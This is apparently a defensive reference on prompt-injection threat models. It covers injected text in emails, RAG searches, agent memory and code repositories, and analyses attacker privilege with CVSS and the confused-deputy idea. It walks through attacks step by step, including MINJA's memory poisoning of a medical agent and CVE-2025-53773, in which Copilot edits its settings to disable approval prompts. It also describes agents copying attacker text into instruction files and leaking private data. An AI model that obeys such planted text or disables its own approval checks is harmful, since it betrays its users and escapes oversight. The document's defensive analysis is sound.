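Stronger defences clearly helped in the contest. In the second phase, no submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences combined, but several defences had changed at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. An unprotected system can be far weaker. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, a Forcepoint test from August 2026, Gibney hid an instruction in an email to an unguarded summariser, and the attack worked every time.

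### Text that waits for a query

An email in the clerk's mailbox does nothing until the assistant reads it. Many assistants can't read a whole mailbox or document store at once, so their software searches it and passes the model a few of the results. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For text planted in such a collection, the chance of reaching the model's input is

a = u × r,

where u is the probability that someone asks a question on the right subject while the text is there, and r is the probability that the search then ranks the text high enough to be included.

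Suppose there is a 40% chance that the clerk asks about overdue invoices this month, and a 50% chance that the search then includes the attacker's email. The email has a 20% chance of reaching the model. If the model would obey it 5% of the time, the attack has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who learns which words the clerk uses might raise the chance that the search includes the email to 90%, and the chance of success to 1.8%, without making the instruction any more persuasive.

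PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024, used planted texts with two parts, one written to match an expected question and the other to produce the attacker's chosen answer. Much of this text was false information, so it would fall outside the stricter definition of prompt injection, but an attacker can use the same design to deliver an instruction.

At two of the four levels in the LLMail-Inject contest, an attack could work only if a search retrieved the attacker's email. The simulated user asked about a named project or a budget, and the software returned the ten most relevant emails. Some teams wrote the subject line to match the query and put the instruction in the body. Across all levels, about 98% of first-phase submissions reached the model's input, but this figure is a poor guide to real mailboxes because the other two levels always included the attacker's email. At the search levels,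 participants knew how retrieval worked, and their emails competed with only a small set of synthetic ones.

The criminals in Zscaler's report divided their pages in the same way, with keywords for the search engine and hidden instructions for the agent. The keywords limited the attack's reach, because a page built to appear in searches for a particular software package is unlikely to reach an agent searching for something unrelated.

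The heating company can reduce a by changing what its searches cover. For example, when the clerk asks about internal budgets, the software could leave out email from outside the company. That would block a stranger's email while excluding little useful information. It wouldn't work for questions about supplier invoices, because the clerk needs the assistant to read mail from outsiders, including some who have never written before.

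## Stored memory and code repositories

If the accounts clerk's assistant saves something from a supplier's invoice to its notes, the supplier's text can affect the assistant's work long after the clerk has deleted the email. A code repository can similarly keep an outsider's text. When the assistant reads that text again, it may mistake the text for its own notes or the company's rules.

The text takes effect some time after the attacker writes it, perhaps months later. A threat model needs one entry for when the text is written and another for when it takes effect, because much can change in between.

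| | Writing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March | 20 June |
| What the attacker does | Sends an invoice | Nothing |
| What the clerk does | Asks for a summary of the invoice | Asks the assistant to chase a late payment |
| What the assistant does | Saves a false note about where to send payment details | Loads the note and follows it |
| What it needs permission to do | Add a note | Send email from the clerk's address |
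| Trace left behind | The invoice and the new note | The sent email |

The attacker knows the system only as it was when they wrote the note. If the company replaces its model in May, the note has to work on a model the attacker never tested.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats persistence through memory as a separate stage of an attack, after the injected text has entered the model's input. It also describes a much shorter delay, in which the text instructs the agent to act when the user next says thanks. Some agents fix their plan before they read any outside text, so that the text can't change it. The delayed instruction gets past this defence because the agent is making a new plan by the time the user replies.

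The delay also changes the arithmetic. Let w be the probability that a text causes the system to save it, v the probability that a later session loads the saved entry, and q, as before, the probability that the model obeys it. If sessions are independent, the chance that the attack works at least once in k later sessions is

w × [1 − (1 − vq)ᵏ].

Suppose w is 10% and vq is 3%. The attack has a 0.3% chance of working in any one later session, but a 9.5% chance of working at least once in a hundred sessions, which is almost as high as w, the chance of getting the note saved. Limiting each supplier to one email a day would not change this result, since k depends on how often the clerk uses the assistant.

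### What an agent saves and when it loads it

An agent's long-term memory may contain facts about the user, records of past tasks, or procedures for repeating a task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent comes to save something.

| What prompts the save | What determines the content | How an outsider could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
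| An instruction to remember something | The instruction | Put such an instruction in a document the agent will read |
| A standing rule in the system prompt to keep useful information | The model's judgement of what is useful | Write a false statement that looks worth keeping |
| A long session that the software has to shorten | The model's summary | Repeat a claim until it seems important, or make the text long enough to force a summary |
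| A completed task that the agent turns into a procedure | The model's judgement of which steps mattered | Get an extra step into a task that otherwise succeeds |

The outsider in this threat model can't read or edit the memory, write as the user, or see the agent's reasoning. They don't know which model the agent uses, and rely on its public documentation. But they can put text in the web pages, documents, emails and tool results that the agent reads.

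Dash and colleagues tested this outsider's attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. After each attack, they checked whether the agent had saved the malicious instruction. If it had, they opened a new session and made a related request. OpenClaw saved the instruction in 34% of cases on average, and the saved instruction influenced the later session in 17% of those. The figures for HERMES were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

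The agents load their memories differently, which probably explains part of this gap. HERMES puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it. HERMES also saves memories more readily, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loading. In the email, Slack and web tests, Dash and colleagues supplied the malicious text in a labelled block alongside the user's request, which is simpler than having a real agent fetch it.

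Measuring only how often an attack saves a memory can mislead a defender about which attacks are dangerous. On OpenClaw, a direct instruction to remember something saved a memory in 18% of cases. A conditional instruction, which waited for the user to give a common reply such as "yes", did so in 68%. But the memories from the conditional attack were much less likely to influence a later session, so the rates for both saving a memory and influencing a later session were about 8% for the direct attack and 9% for the conditional one.

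Some of these attacks plant only false information, such as a claim that staff should re-enter their passwords at a certain address, so they fall outside the strict definition of prompt injection. But if HERMES saves the claim, it will appear in later system prompts, where the model's rules normally appear. A company should probably include such text in its threat model even if it doesn't call it prompt injection.

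### Editing the memory or causing a save

Some attackers can edit the memory directly. *AgentPoison* (2024) describes an early attack that adds malicious records to an agent's memory or to the collection of documents it searches. The attacker uses an optimisation program to choose a trigger phrase, so that a request containing the phrase will retrieve those records. The attack does not require training the model, and it outperformed four other methods on three agents.

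*AgentPoison* assumes that the attacker can edit the store and get the trigger into a later request. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) notes that the ability to edit entries is a stronger assumption than later attacks need. At the heating company, the attacker would have to be a database administrator or someone who had broken in. If the assistant searched a wiki that every employee could edit, though, any employee would have that ability.

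*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker needs only to send queries and read the answers, as an ordinary user can. In one version, the attacker wants a medical agent to return patient B's records when a doctor asks about patient A. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up patient B. The agent does so, and saves the question together with its own reasoning.
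2. The attacker sends similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent uses its earlier records as examples, so it keeps making the switch. Eventually it saves an ordinary-looking question about patient A alongside reasoning that leads to patient B.
3. A doctor asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the saved records because the questions are similar, and copies the reasoning.

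Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended malicious record, and 76.8% of the victims' later queries triggered the malicious reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of medical records to 98.9% on one version of the shopping agent.

These results depend on users sharing a memory. If each user had a separate one, the attacker in the example would corrupt only their own answers. Shared memory is plausible in a hospital, where a query the agent has solved for one doctor can help it answer another. It is less plausible for consumer assistants. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting controls whether conversations are used for training and doesn't load one person's saved notes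 into another person's chat. They also suggest that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking an account, but that attacker would have different access from the one in the example.

MINJA also works better when the memory contains few genuine records about the victim. Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's queries with 30 or 50 from other users, none of which mentioned the patient, product or other term under attack. When they raised the number of other queries from 25 to 100, the success rate on one set of medical records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They suggest this happened because queries in this set are short and similar for every patient, so harmless records compete with the malicious ones. On a second medical set the rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on the shopping agent it hardly changed.

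Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested MINJA on agents whose memory already contained genuine records about the victim. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. The rates fell to 6.67% and zero when the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient.

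This was a small study of one pair of patients. Its agent found records by comparing spelling, which favours genuine questions that mention the same patient number. The attacker sent two queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 for each pair, though doubling the number to four made no significant difference. Sunil and colleagues describe 50 variants of the attack, but the 6.67% figure must rest on a different number of runs, because no whole number out of 50 gives that percentage. Even so, a fall this large suggests that MINJA's headline rates apply best to a new system, or to a patient nobody has asked about before.

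When several agents share a memory, an attacker may control one of them. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tests a malicious agent that works with others on earlier tasks and leaves records that mislead them later. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the attack succeeded in 79.5% of cases, although the malicious agent took no part in the final task. Earlier insider attacks succeeded in at most 18.1%. Removing a malicious agent therefore doesn't end its influence unless someone also removes the records of its work.

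The heating company can rule out the simplest form of MINJA by keeping separate notes for the public chat window and the staff, but it must still consider text that reaches a staff member's own session.

### Planting a memory in someone else's assistant

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studies an attacker who has no account on the victim's assistant and can't see or edit its memory. The attacker controls part of a document that the victim will give the assistant, and uses it to plant a false memory about the victim, such as a preference for a certain brand. The attacker could reuse one template across many documents and false memories.

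In simulations that imitated the memory tools of commercial assistants, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For memories intended to change what an agent does with its tools, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. The surrounding software also affected the results, as GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when it ran in an imitation of Claude's or Gemini's setup.

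A saved memory had little effect unless the victim later raised a related subject. When a separate model chose which memories to load, it retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. For the memories about tools, the whole attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded on 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model, and on at most 5% of unrelated ones. The attacker therefore has to predict the subject of the victim's later requests but not their timing.

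Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on the ordinary web versions of three consumer assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These tests confirm that the weakness existed in products people were using, but they don't measure how common it was, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked. The counts also cover only whether the memory was saved, not how often it would have changed a later conversation.

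The same access became more dangerous when the attacker knew the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to write a system prompt that told the assistant not to form memories from outside content. With this prompt, the rate at which Kimi saved false memories about preferences and behaviour fell from 95% to 6.2%. When they then optimised the attack with access to the defended prompt's format, the rate rose to 64.6%. It rose from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and stayed at zero for Claude.

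How an agent stores memories also affects how vulnerable it is. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and measured corruption rates of 55% to 67%. Memories that kept text in intact blocks were the most vulnerable, while those that split it into separate facts were more robust. Text that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than text from the user.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often text planted in one task affects an agent's later tasks. The attacker added a malicious passage to one tool result in the first task and did not interfere again. The tests covered five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. In 93 series of tasks, the passage achieved the attacker's goal in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on the memory system. When another model improved the passage using a description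 of each memory system and feedback from test runs, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

With the improved passage, the agent was more likely to pursue the attacker's goal in a given later task than in the task where it first read the passage, whichever of the five memory systems it used. With Mem0, for example, the rate was 21% for a later task and 9.7% for the initial one. A company that monitored only the session in which outside text arrived would underestimate the danger.

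The results also show why the formula with k is only a rough guide. With the original passage and the memory system Letta, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 15.3% of later tasks, but these tasks fell within only 16.7% of the series. If tasks were independent, the successes would have been spread across many more series. Instead, the passage seems to have affected a few series heavily and most not at all.

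Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer series of tasks and a memory that already held about 48 harmless conversations. In Letta, the planted text then had no effect on later tasks. In another system, Memora, it affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but these were spread over 45% of the series. A well-used memory therefore gives some protection, though how much depends on the design.

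### Where an outsider can write in a code repository

A repository stores a project's files and discussion of them. On a public site, people can open issues to report faults and pull requests to propose changes, which a maintainer can accept or reject. Coding agents may read all of this, but who can write each part varies.

| Where the text is | Who can put it there | When a coding agent reads it |
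|---|---|---|
| Issues, and comments on issues or pull requests | In most public repositories, anyone with an account | When someone asks about them, or when software passes them to the agent |
| Files in a pull request | Usually anyone with an account | When the agent reviews the proposed change |
| Accepted code, code comments and documentation | Someone with commit rights, or an outsider whose change a maintainer accepts | When it works on those files |
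| Dependencies, meaning packages by other people that the project uses | The package's publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account | When it inspects the package or its documentation |
| Documentation on other websites | The site's owner | When it looks something up |
| Instruction files for coding agents | The same people as for accepted code, or the owner of a repository that the victim copies | Automatically, when it starts work |

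Most outsiders can't write to a private repository, but their text may still reach it through other people. Suppose a customer of the heating company reports a fault in the chat window and the assistant opens a support ticket. A developer then pastes the customer's description into a bug report. When the assistant reads the bug report the following month, the customer's text appears under the developer's name.

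Instruction files, which tell an agent how to work on a project, are the closest equivalent to saved memory. Many coding tools load them automatically. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a review by Maloyan and Namiot (January 2026), describes a test framework called AIShellJack that exploits this automatic loading. The attacker puts malicious instructions in the file, a developer copies the repository and opens it, and the coding agent follows the file as trusted configuration. The attacker doesn't need any rights in the developer's own repository. It is a separate question, about privilege, whether a maintainer who writes such a file for their own project is attacking anyone.

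The framework's 314 attacks succeeded in 41% to 84% of cases. Maloyan and Namiot present this range as the difference between coding tools, but give the same two figures for the attacker's least and most successful goals. The figures are safer to use as evidence that the attack often worked than as a comparison of tools.

### How the review classifies attacks

Maloyan and Namiot draw on 78 studies and classify attacks on coding assistants by delivery, modality and propagation. Delivery is how the text arrives, whether directly from the user, indirectly through outside content, or through the protocol that connects the agent to its tools. Modality is the form the attack takes, such as plain text, code whose meaning misleads the agent, or an image. Propagation is whether the attack happens once, persists, or spreads to other repositories or agents.

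None of these categories covers what the attacker knows. The review's threat model ranks attackers at three levels by access. The lowest can place content in repositories and on web pages, the next can also publish tools, and the highest can also intercept network traffic. Mao and colleagues list the attacker's knowledge separately in their tests of Claude Code and Codex. The review's lowest level also combines people with different rights, since it covers both issues, which almost anyone can open, and code comments, which a maintainer usually has to accept.

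The review's classification is more useful than its statistics. Its abstract mentions 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but its introduction mentions 31 and 12. The review also reports that 73% of "tested platforms" fail to enforce at least one security boundary, although Maloyan and Namiot ran no replication experiments. Their comparison covers five platforms, and 73% of five is not a whole number.

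### From an issue to a settings file

CVE-2025-53773, a confirmed vulnerability in the review, shows how text from an outsider can cause a lasting change. It affected GitHub Copilot, which can edit files in a developer's project. Copilot normally asked for approval before using certain tools, but a setting could turn these requests off, and Copilot could edit the file containing that setting. Maloyan and Namiot describe the attack in five steps.

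1. An outsider puts an injection in a GitHub issue or a code comment.
2. A developer asks Copilot to analyse it.
3. The injection presents a change to the settings file as part of the fix.
4. Copilot makes the change, which turns off the requests for approval.
5. A later injection can run commands on the developer's computer without the developer seeing a request.

In this attack, the outsider wrote the issue using rights that anyone might have, and Copilot wrote the setting using the developer's rights. Deleting the issue after the fourth step would leave the setting in place. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring explicit user action before approvals could be turned off.

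The review would put this outsider at its lowest level, because they only post text. But they also have to know that the setting exists, that it turns off approvals and that Copilot can edit it. They could learn this from public documentation and their own copy of the product.

CVE-2025-53773 is a flaw in a tool that developers run on their own computers, so it isn't evidence that outsiders have attacked automated builds. An automated build is a set of scripts that a service runs when someone changes the code, opens a pull request or files an issue. Some teams include a coding agent in these scripts, for example to sort new issues or review proposed changes.

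An automated build would remove two obstacles from the Copilot attack. The outsider wouldn't have to wait for a developer to ask about the issue, because opening it could start the agent, and nobody would be there to approve each of the agent's actions. Maloyan and Namiot rate Claude Code as the least vulnerable of their five platforms partly because it requires confirmation before it uses tools. Mao and colleagues, however, ran it without the usual requests for approval, as a team might in a build, so the rating applies only when confirmation is required.

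The build may also hold passwords or keys for publishing software. If the heating company wanted an agent to sort incoming issues, it could run the agent in a separate job that has no keys and can only add labels. An issue containing an injection might then get the wrong label, but the agent could not change the code.

Attackers can also target the files that control a build. In tests by Mao and colleagues, six routine edits removed a security scan, though the instructions came from the user rather than from an issue. Once someone has accepted such edits, every later build runs without the scan, and the attacker doesn't have to inject anything again.

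### Detection and clean-up

| | Saved memory | Code repository |
|---|---|---|
| How long the text lasts | Until someone deletes it or the system overwrites it; it may also be copied into newer notes | In the current files until someone changes them; in the history and in other people's copies after that |
| Record of who wrote it | Often none, or only the session in which the agent saved it | An account name and date, though the account may be stolen or belong to someone who pasted the text |
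| Who might notice it | The user, if they look through their saved memories | Reviewers, for files; perhaps nobody, for an old issue |
| How to remove it | Delete the entry and everything derived from it | Reverse the change, and warn anyone who has copied it |

Repositories have a clear advantage in detection because they keep a history of file changes. A company can require a second person to approve any change to an instruction file or build script, but not issues and comments, which appear as soon as someone posts them. Web pages may also hide part of an issue from human readers. In one attack the review describes, the instructions are in a markup comment inside the issue. The coding agent reads them and collects data from private repositories, which its access token also covers.

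Most memory systems have no equivalent of a reviewer. Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way to track where entries came from, and typically don't check what the model decides to save before saving it. They tried four injection detectors on their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable instructions or triggers, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help.

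Dong and colleagues had a similar problem detecting MINJA. When they told GPT-4o which kind of substitution to look for, it flagged 131 of 135 malicious queries on one set of medical records, but none of 135 on the shopping agent. When they told it to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping queries. On the medical records it caught 123, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. A detector may fail entirely against the attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, which plants several records that are each harmless on their own.

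Clean-up is harder when the system has made copies of the malicious text. Yang and colleagues distinguished the entries the agent saved when it first read the malicious passage from those it wrote or altered later. With the improved passage, later entries were present in 37% to 63% of the sessions in which malicious text resurfaced. In one memory system, they were the only source in 17.5% of these sessions, so deleting the original entries would not have stopped the attack in those sessions.

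*MemAudit* (2026) proposes a way to search an agent's memory after an attack. The method both estimates how much each entry affects the agent's behaviour and looks for entries that fit poorly with the rest. Its tests include MINJA attacks on a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. A company could use such a method to find entries worth checking, but someone would first have to suspect an attack.

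Restoring an earlier version of the memory is simpler if the company knows when the attacker's text arrived. In the supplier's invoice example, the company would discover the problem on 20 June and have to go back to 2 March, losing more than three months of useful notes. If each note had a date, a source and a list of the notes it was based on, the company could delete only those that came from the invoice. It would also need email and session logs going back at least to 2 March, or it might find the false note without being able to tell who planted it.

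## Privileges of the attacker and authority of the system

The supplier who used an invoice to plant a false note had no right to send email for the heating company. The assistant had that right because it used the clerk's login, and the note let the supplier exploit it. Writers on prompt injection use "privilege" for the attacker's rights, for the system's rights, and for the weight a model should give to a piece of text. A threat model needs a separate entry for each.

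| | What it covers | Who decides it | In the supplier's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker privilege | The rights the attacker already holds in the system | Whoever manages accounts and permissions | None, since anyone can email an invoice |
| Standing of the text | How much weight the model should give to text in a particular position | The model's maker, through training, and the developer, by choosing where the text goes | Low in the invoice, probably higher once the assistant had saved it as a note |
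| System authority | The data the system can read and the actions it can take | The company, through the tools and logins it provides | Reading the clerk's mailbox and sending from the clerk's address |

In a 2024 paper, OpenAI researchers named the ranking of instructions by authority the "instruction hierarchy". The system prompt ranks highest, the user's messages come next, and text returned by tools, such as a web page, ranks lowest. Training teaches the model to ignore a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Brodt and colleagues class this training as a probabilistic defence, which makes attacks less likely to work but doesn't guarantee that they fail.

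The standing of a text depends on its position in the input, not on who wrote it. A message that the heating company's managing director types into the chat window has a user's standing, while text that a junior developer adds to the system prompt has the highest standing. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, the website visitors who forged system messages had no rights in the system, but their text had the same standing as a developer's.

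### The confused deputy

Hardy named this kind of misuse long before language models, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare let the compiler write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records.

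Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. The compiler therefore overwrote the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the customer and Tymshare but had no way to specify whose authority it was using. It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and Tymshare's to write the statistics.

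The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. An assistant can become dangerous in the same way when a developer connects it to a new tool, even if its model and prompt stay the same.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because the customer didn't have one.

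David C argues that developers should treat prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could fix its compiler by making it specify an authority for each file, but a language model can't reliably separate requests from different sources. David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct use of the model's tools, and to constrain those tools with checks that don't depend on a model. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

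Capabilities can still help in the software around the model. When the clerk asks for a summary of one email, the software could let the assistant read that message and do nothing else. An attacker could confuse the model just as easily but would gain very little.

### Privilege gain

David C's worst case suits an attacker who starts with no rights, but overstates the danger from one who already has some. The difference can be written as

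G = S − R,

where S is the set of things a successful injection can make the system do, R is the set of things the attacker's own rights already allow, and G is the privilege gain. The minus sign means removing from S everything that is also in R. This formula is this reference's own and isn't a standard measure.

Suppose a logged-in customer gets the heating company's assistant to change a delivery date. If the ordering software lets the assistant change only that customer's orders, and the customer could have changed the date on the website, G is empty. If the assistant can change anyone's orders, G contains every other customer's deliveries. A check in the ordering software therefore determines whether the same message to the same model is harmless or serious.

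The formula works only if the entries are specific. "Send an email" is too vague, because an email from the clerk's address will persuade people who would ignore one from the supplier. Each entry should also include any approval the action normally requires. A developer who needs a colleague's approval to change the code would gain something from an assistant that can change it without approval.

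R should record what the access controls permit, even if company policy forbids it. Otherwise, every misuse of a legitimate account would count as a privilege gain, and the company might look for a fault in the assistant when the problem was an employee with too many rights.

### Hard cases

A user who redirects their own assistant may gain no privilege. If a member of the heating company's staff tells the assistant to ignore its instructions about tone and write a rude email, they gain none because they could have written the email themselves, though the company may still object. A customer who gets the public chatbot to do their homework does gain free use of a model that the company pays for, but a limit on messages would probably be enough to control this.

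An administrator who edits the system prompt has the authority to instruct the model, so a malicious edit isn't prompt injection. But the administrator may not have the right to read staff email, and could gain access to it by adding a line that tells the assistant to copy them into every reply. A filter that examines incoming documents would miss this insider's abuse of a legitimate right because the malicious line is in the system prompt. The company could require a second person to approve changes to the prompt, and prevent the assistant from adding recipients regardless of what the prompt tells it.

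A maintainer who writes an instruction file for coding agents working on their own project isn't attacking anyone. But if a stranger copies the repository and the stranger's agent loads the file, the maintainer's text can direct an agent on a computer where the maintainer has no rights. The maintainer then gains whatever privileges that agent has there. Whether the file is an injection therefore depends on whose agent reads it and what it contains.

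An outsider may also get text into an instruction file. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* describes a demonstration on Codex that researchers disclosed in August 2026. On its first run, the agent copied text from an attacker's issue into AGENTS.md, and on its second run it loaded that text as authoritative instructions. The attacker's rights hadn't changed, but their text had moved from an issue, which anyone could write, into a file normally reserved for maintainers.

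In August 2024, researchers showed that a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant leak material from a private channel. A colleague who can post in the public channel but can't read the private one could use this to obtain the private material. Calling this attacker an "insider" would hide what they gain, because they don't have access to the private channel.

An attacker may benefit from hijacking a colleague's assistant even if the two have identical rights, because the logs will show the action under the victim's name. For example, the attacker could delete a file that both can already delete, then blame the victim. The threat model should record this ability to shift blame separately from any gain in privileges, and the logs should show which outside text the assistant had read before it acted.

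**A compromised tool supplier.** Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Brodt and colleagues list an attack from April 2025 in which a malicious MCP server extracted users' conversations with their agents. A tool's supplier already needs to see the requests that the agent sends to the tool, so the attacker gains the rest of the conversation. But if the tool runs on the user's computer with the user's full permissions, its supplier may be able to take the conversation directly. An injection would then add a step that might fail, and would be useful only if it helped to hide the theft from software that scans for malicious code.

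A more serious supply-chain attack occurred in July 2025. According to Vexlint's *Prompt Injection: How Your AI Coding Tools Get Hacked*, an attacker submitted a change to the public repository for Amazon's Q coding assistant, obtained administrator credentials through a misconfigured workflow, and put a malicious prompt in an official release. More than 964,000 people had installed the extension. Someone who can alter an official release can usually also add ordinary malicious code, so making the model more resistant to injection would have removed only one of the attacker's options. Restricting who can publish a release and having a second person review it would be more useful.

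### Privileges in CVSS

CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws, measures impact in a way that resembles privilege gain. Version 4.0, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), counts only the increase in access or other harm that an attack causes. If an attacker could already read some data and gains the ability to change it, the scorer records harm to the data's integrity but none to its confidentiality. The two measures differ when an attacker goes from partial to complete access to secret data, because CVSS scores the complete access, while G would leave out the part the attacker already had.

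The Privileges Required field is None if the attacker needs no login, Low if they need an ordinary user's rights, and High if they need something like an administrator's control. User Interaction records whether anyone other than the attacker must take part. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, such as viewing an altered web page. Active interaction is a deliberate act, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a security warning.

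No field records what the attacker knows. FIRST tells scorers to assume the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target system, including its general configuration and default defences, so a high score is not evidence that someone without that knowledge could carry out the attack.

Secrets are a partial exception, because Attack Complexity is High if the attacker must obtain a secret specific to the target. But FIRST defines a secret as information that can't be obtained through reconnaissance. An encryption key would normally qualify, while a system prompt that leaks through the assistant's replies probably wouldn't.

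The table illustrates how the main version 4.0 fields apply to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is not an official score.

| Field | Possible value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | The attacker could send the email from anywhere |
| Attack Complexity | High, though Low is arguable | The attack had to get past several safeguards, but may have worked repeatedly once someone had found a way |
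| Attack Requirements | Present | Copilot's search had to retrieve the email |
| Privileges Required | None | The sender needed no account at the victim's company |
| User Interaction | Passive | The employee had to ask Copilot a question, but didn't have to open the email or ignore a warning |
| Confidentiality | High | The attack could disclose sensitive company material |
| Integrity | Low | The attack altered Copilot's answer |
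| Availability | None | Copilot kept working |

Under these definitions, "Passive" fits EchoLeak better than the "no user interaction" of the official records.

The Attack Complexity field doesn't account for how many attempts an attacker needs, and Attack Requirements can only be None or Present, so an injection that works once in fifty attempts could receive the same values as one that works half the time. FIRST asks anyone who publishes a score to include the values behind it, which is especially useful for prompt injection because scorers can reasonably disagree about several of them.

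A company can also adjust a vendor's score to fit its own installation. If the heating company had removed the assistant's access to payroll, for example, it could lower the confidentiality impact of a flaw that exposed whatever the assistant could read. The vendor's base score can't reflect such differences.

### Two kinds of privilege escalation

In ordinary computer security, privilege escalation means gaining rights that one's account doesn't have. Brodt and colleagues use the term differently in their "promptware kill chain", which divides attacks on language-model applications into seven stages.

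1. Initial access: injected text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the attacker jailbreaks the model.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text makes the model look for useful data and tools.
4. Persistence: the text survives in memory or stored documents.
5. Command and control: the hijacked system fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, agents or programs.
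7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, runs code or does other harm.

An attack can skip or combine stages. At the second stage, escalating privileges means getting the model to do things that its training or system prompt forbids. A user who makes a chatbot swear has therefore escalated their privileges, though they have no more rights than before. A stranger whose email makes the heating company's assistant forward a price list may not need this stage, because forwarding messages is part of the assistant's job. Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access can be enough in such a case. But in the ordinary sense of privilege, the stranger has escalated from no access to using a staff member's mailbox.

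*Clinejection* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes an ordinary privilege escalation. The developers of Cline, a coding extension, used an AI agent in one of their repository's automated workflows. An injection made the agent run the attacker's commands, which tampered with a cache. The attacker then used the cache to reach a release workflow with higher privileges. Running an issue-sorting agent in a separate job without publishing keys may therefore not protect those keys if the job shares a cache with one that has them.

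Brodt and colleagues applied their stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Total | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| All | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

By this count, 22 attacks went through at least four stages and none went through more than five. The paper's detailed list of incidents supports 22, although its abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and its introduction gives "at least fifteen", which is the number for the last period alone.

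The list includes a privilege escalation step for 33 of the 36 attacks, but describes only two of these steps as role-play jailbreaks. Many of the others are overridden instructions or bypassed controls, and the step in EchoLeak is the automatic mixing of retrieved text. The count therefore doesn't show how often attackers had to overcome a model's trained refusals.

Attacks on the list became more elaborate, partly because newer products had memory and more tools to exploit. But Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the counts show what attackers could do to these products but not how often criminals do it.

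### Rules that limit the system's authority

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three capabilities that exposes an agent to data theft: reading untrusted content, accessing private data and communicating with the outside world. Removing any one of them should stop an injection from sending private data to an outsider.

The rule cautiously assumes that any untrusted text might take control of the model, regardless of how much the attacker knows or how many attempts they make. But it covers only theft. An agent that can't communicate with the outside world can still delete the company's files.

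Outside communication is also hard to block completely. EchoLeak sent data through an approved Microsoft service. Brodt and colleagues report that in ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, an attacker could pay $5 for an expired web domain that was still on the approved list. PointGuard AI describes a flaw in Claude Code that let an attacker use a pre-approved Hugging Face address to extract data. A list of approved addresses is therefore safe only if an attacker can't receive data through any of them.

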